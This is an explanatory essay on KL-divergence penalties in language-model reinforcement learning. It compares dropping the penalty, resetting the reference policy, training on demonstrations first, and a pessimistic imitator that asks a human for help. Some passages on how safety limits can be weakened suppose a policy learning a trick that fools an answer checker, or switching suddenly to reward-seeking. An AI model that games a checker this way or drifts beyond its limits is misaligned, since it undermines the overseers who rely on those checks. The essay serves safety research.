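Developers can also train a model not to use a harmful ability, and a limit on KL divergence does little to prevent this. Eliminating an action that the base model takes once in a thousand attempts requires a divergence of only 0.001 nats. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that under a KL penalty, making bad outputs rarer eventually lowers the average return, but the calculation above suggests that this loss can be tiny when the output is already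 rare. Finding the behaviour is harder. If a harmful action appears once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing it, so the run will probably give the model no direct feedback on it.

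## Ways to allow new behaviour while keeping a limit

The simplest way to let a model learn behaviour that its base model almost never shows is to stop penalising divergence from the base model. Developers can also measure divergence from a different point, train the base model on examples of the new behaviour first, or use a more cautious reference policy.

### Dropping the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base model. Many published recipes for reasoning models have since set the penalty to zero. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives an early argument for this, on the grounds that a program that checks answers, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. Without the penalty, developers also don't need to keep a copy of the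 reference model in memory, which takes up 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights of two bytes each.

*MiMo* (2025), a report on a Xiaomi model, says that removing the penalty freed the policy without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025) calls the removal common practice and reports neither instability nor over-optimisation. *DeepTool* (2026) includes a penalty in its formula but lists its weight as 0.0. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed the penalty only because the policy and the reference model didn't fit together in the memory of two processors.

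Other developers keep the penalty. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), finds that most papers include one, and *iGRPO* (2026) is a recent example. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that GRPO failed without a penalty when the reward came only at the end, with errors increasing during training. But the networks had started from random weights, so the penalty kept the policy near a recent copy of itself. The result is therefore evidence for taking small steps, but offers little evidence for staying close to a base model.

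Even without a penalty, GRPO usually limits the size of each step, which slows the policy's movement away from the base model but doesn't keep it close. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability under the policy that produced the sample, and stops encouraging an increase once the ratio reaches a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1.2, a token's probability can grow by a factor of about 80 million over 100 rounds. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used a ceiling of 11 in the first stage of training.

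Dropping the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model allows any behaviour that training can find and reward. It also means that closeness to that model no longer limits what the trained model does, so safety depends on the quality of the reward, tests of the trained model and monitoring after release.

### How the penalty is calculated

Even developers who keep the penalty may not get the protection that the safety argument assumes. For each token the model samples, GRPO's usual penalty is β times

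x − ln x − 1, where x = ρ/π

Here ρ and π are the token's probabilities under the reference policy and the new policy. Averaged over the new policy's samples, this expression equals the KL divergence, KL(π ‖ ρ). But training uses the expression's gradient to change the weights. The gradient given in *iGRPO* implies that, for each choice of token, the average gradient equals that of KL(ρ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction.

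The direction of the divergence makes a large difference for rare behaviour. Suppose the reference policy takes an action once in a million times and the new policy takes it half the time. The new policy's divergence from the reference is 6.2 nats, but the reference's divergence from the new policy is only 0.69 nats. If the reference took the action once in a trillion times, the first figure would rise to 13.1 nats and the second would still be 0.69. The usual gradient therefore does little to discourage a policy from adding something the reference almost never does.

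Suppose a single choice has a reward of 1, a β of 0.1 and an initial success rate of one in a million. As calculated earlier, a true KL penalty limits the success rate to about 2%. The usual gradient instead pushes the policy towards a success rate of about 90%, however rare success was at first, provided that a success occurs during training.

The usual gradient can also be very noisy. If the reference policy gives a token a probability of 10% and the new policy gives it 0.01%, x is 1,000, and a single sample of that token has a very large effect on the update. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes this problem and corrects the gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several versions of the penalty by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a β of 0.1. The versions with a correct gradient always did better than the usual one. Some of the harm researchers attribute to the penalty may therefore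 come from how they calculate it.

### An excavator that kept its old skills

A KL penalty can interfere very little with learning a new task when that task is close to the old one. In *ExT*, Zhai, Terenzi and colleagues (2025) trained a network with about 25 million weights to operate an excavator. The network first learned to imitate simulated demonstrations of digging, dumping soil and moving the arm. They then used reinforcement learning to adapt its digging to three unfamiliar conditions: a stair-shaped limit on depth, soil with unusual properties and a smaller shovel.

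Adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy changed performance in the three conditions by −0.6%, −0.4% and +1.3%. But without the penalty, the excavator became much less accurate at moving its arm to a target, whichever condition it had adapted to. The penalty greatly reduced this forgetting, even though the reinforcement learning involved only digging. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that divergence on a new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks.

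The comparison was done in simulation, although the researchers also ran pretrained policies on a real excavator. The changes in conditions were also fairly small. The new shovel, for example, was 1.1 metres wide instead of 1.4, so a policy close to the old one could probably handle it. A penalty might hinder learning much more when success requires something the pretrained policy almost never does. Vassoyan and colleagues' weighted penalty is meant to reduce this problem by relaxing the restraint where the base model has low confidence.

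### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training, as in *DeepSeekMath*. This resets the measured divergence to zero, so the policy can move further. *ProRL*, which reported gains from prolonged training, uses this method. As the survey explains, standard training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference outweighs the reward.

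*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, describes a series of eight training runs, starting from a model with 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. When scores on validation problems fell or stopped improving, the researchers sometimes reset the reference policy and the optimiser, which keeps a running record of recent updates. Programming scores dropped sharply when the researchers extended the first run, but the second run, which used the same settings after a reset, kept improving.

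It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from moving the reference policy. Resetting the optimiser may have helped too, and later runs also changed the data, the reward or the number of attempts. The penalty's weight was only 0.0001, so even a divergence of 800 nats over a whole answer would subtract 0.08 from the reward. The researchers kept the penalty because it helped preserve the variety of the model's outputs. They think the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models that haven't had supervised training.

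*DeepSeek-R1* describes resetting the reference policy on a fixed schedule. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps and replaced its reference policy with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Once the reference policy has a habit like this, the penalty no longer pulls the model back towards its original style. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

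Resets can take a policy far from the original model even when each stage stays close to the last. Suppose training has ten stages, and in each one the policy may diverge by 10 nats from where that stage began. In each stage, an event that had a probability of 1 in 22,026 under the previous policy becomes certain, while the relative probabilities within that event stay the same. After ten stages, the policy always does something the original model would do about once in 10⁴³ attempts, and it is 100 nats from the original. A single limit of 10 nats from the original would have allowed that behaviour only about 10% of the time.

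The final policy's divergence from the original model can be much higher than the sum of the divergences at each stage, because KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose making an action certain would require a divergence of 500 nats from the original model. A first stage can raise the action's probability to 1% with a divergence of 4.9 nats, and a second can make it certain with a further 4.6. The final policy is then 500 nats from the original, though each stage moved it less than 5. Training would never find such an action by sampling the original model, but might reach it gradually by learning related skills.

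Resetting the reference to the current policy lets the policy reach anything it can learn through a series of steps, but no longer guarantees that it stays close to the original model. Developers can recover some of that protection by also limiting divergence from the original, or by testing each policy before making it the new reference. If the tests miss a bad habit, though, the penalty will help preserve it. During NVIDIA's third run, the model began repeating answers without stopping. If the researchers had used that policy as the next reference, the penalty would have discouraged the model from moving away from that repetition.

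### Widening the prior first

Developers can make the behaviour they want more common before the limit applies by training the base model on demonstrations of it and using the result as the reference policy. For example, if this training raises the probability of a proof technique from one in a billion to one in a hundred, making the technique certain requires a divergence of 4.6 nats instead of 20.7, so a limit of 5 nats is enough.

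Training on demonstrations is more selective than raising the limit to 21 nats, which would also permit every other behaviour with a probability of one in a billion. Demonstrations can favour sound proofs over equally rare tricks, but they may also unintentionally change other behaviour, because the network uses the same weights for other tasks.

Demonstrations also make it easier for training to find the new behaviour. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' experiments showed that a training run needs a certain number of early successes. Qu describes training between pretraining and reinforcement learning as a way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. This preparation may require different data from the data that most improves the model's immediate scores.

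Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only for writing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, did not learn it. Models first trained on examples, a fifth of which contained the quotation, learned it quickly.

The largest published examples of widening the prior come from DeepSeek. To prepare for R1, the company sampled answers from R1-Zero and kept the correct, readable ones. People rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others, and people checked the results. Supervised training on thousands of these examples produced R1's starting point. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 non-reasoning examples for another round of supervised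 training.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a similar process. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics, programming and search, each with large-scale reinforcement learning. It then used their answers to train a single general model, which performed almost as well as the specialists. Further reinforcement learning removed the difference.

A penalty measured from that general model doesn't count how far the specialists had moved from the pretrained model. The reference policy already includes some of their new behaviour, so distillation can have much the same effect as resetting the reference. Yue and colleagues compared distilled and base models and showed that distillation can greatly increase the number of problems a model solves. But the later limit is only as trustworthy as the models and people that supplied the examples for distillation.

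People can inspect examples before training on them, which is an advantage over letting a policy drift. But the full set for R1 contained about 805,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, which would take one person about 120 years to read at 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Suppose one example in 800 contains a trick that fools the answer checker, and the new reference policy produces the trick at the same rate. A policy trained from it could then use the trick every time while moving only 6.7 nats from the reference, well within a limit of 10.

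### A cautious imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe a pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It uses Bayes' theorem to weight many possible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. It treats a model as plausible if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

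Suppose an imitator has two plausible models of a chemical plant operator. The first gives a 70% probability to opening a valve and 30% to waiting. The second gives 50% to opening the valve, 49% to waiting and 1% to switching off an alarm. The imitator opens the valve 50% of the time, waits 30% of the time and asks the operator the remaining 20% of the time. It never switches off the alarm by itself, because the first model gives that action zero probability.

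This method avoids the problem with unprecedented events. If the plausible set gains a program that predicts a sudden switch to seeking reward, that program can't raise the probability that the imitator gives to any action. It can only lower some probabilities, which makes the imitator ask for help more often.

The guarantee depends on the correct model of the demonstrator staying in the plausible set. If that model starts with weight w, the chance that it is never removed is at least 1 − α/w. For a starting weight of one in a million and an α of one in a billion, the chance is at least 99.9%. As long as the correct model remains, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Cohen and colleagues prove that any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never take an action, no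 policy within the limit can take it either.

The limit can also block harmless actions when the imitator is unsure. Suppose the demonstrator takes each of two actions half the time, but the imitator takes each only 25% of the time and asks for help the other 50%. Even a policy that copies the demonstrator exactly diverges from the imitator by 0.69 nats at this choice, so 15 such choices would exceed a limit of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the trained policy decline to act, and recommend that it ask for help when people are available.

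The need for help should fade as the imitator learns. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, some of whom leave if a restaurant lacks a Michelin star. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of restaurant requests, and no client left.

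The guarantee about how often the imitator asks is much weaker. It limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. If all the models in the travel example start with equal weight, that limit is about 10⁵⁰, but even an imitator that asked at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768. The theorem shows that requests eventually become rare, but in this example the limit is too high to help estimate when.

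Nobody knows how to build a practical version of the imitator for a large language model. In its most general form, it would have to consider every program that might describe the demonstrator. Considering only programs that run quickly makes the calculation possible in principle but still leaves far too many programs. The guarantee also fails if the correct model isn't among those considered, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that including it is often unrealistic.

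Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the important possibilities. If five models learn from the same plant records, they may all assign the same small probability to switching off the alarm. Taking the lowest of the five probabilities would offer no more protection than using one model.

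A working version could make the demonstrators' rare successes reliable, but it couldn't use a brilliant strategy that none of them would ever follow. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that any KL limit strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could restrict the potential of superhuman intelligence. They hope for "decently-superhuman" performance without catastrophe, but offer "no roadmap to A+ performance".

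### Comparing the approaches

Suppose the original model produces some behaviour once in a billion attempts. The table shows how often a trained policy could produce it under each approach, assuming that training can find the behaviour and that any KL limit is 10 nats.

| Approach | How often the policy could show the behaviour | What safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit from the original model | About half the time | The original model almost never acting dangerously |
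| No penalty | Always | The reward, tests and monitoring |
| Limit with a reset reference | Always, after two stages | Checks on each new reference policy |
| Demonstrations first, then a limit | Always, if the demonstrations make it common enough | The examples and whoever supplied them |
| Limit from a pessimistic imitator | Never, if the demonstrators would never do it | The demonstrators, and a correct model of them in the plausible set |

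Resetting needs only two stages because the first can raise the behaviour's frequency to one half using 9.7 nats, and the second can make it certain using another 0.7 nats.

Developers could also keep giving a pessimistic imitator new demonstrations. Each time the imitator asks for help, it gets another example of what the demonstrator would do. If experts start using a new proof technique, the imitator can learn it too, and the limit will then allow the trained policy to use it more reliably. The range of permitted behaviour would grow, but only as people showed what they were willing to do themselves.
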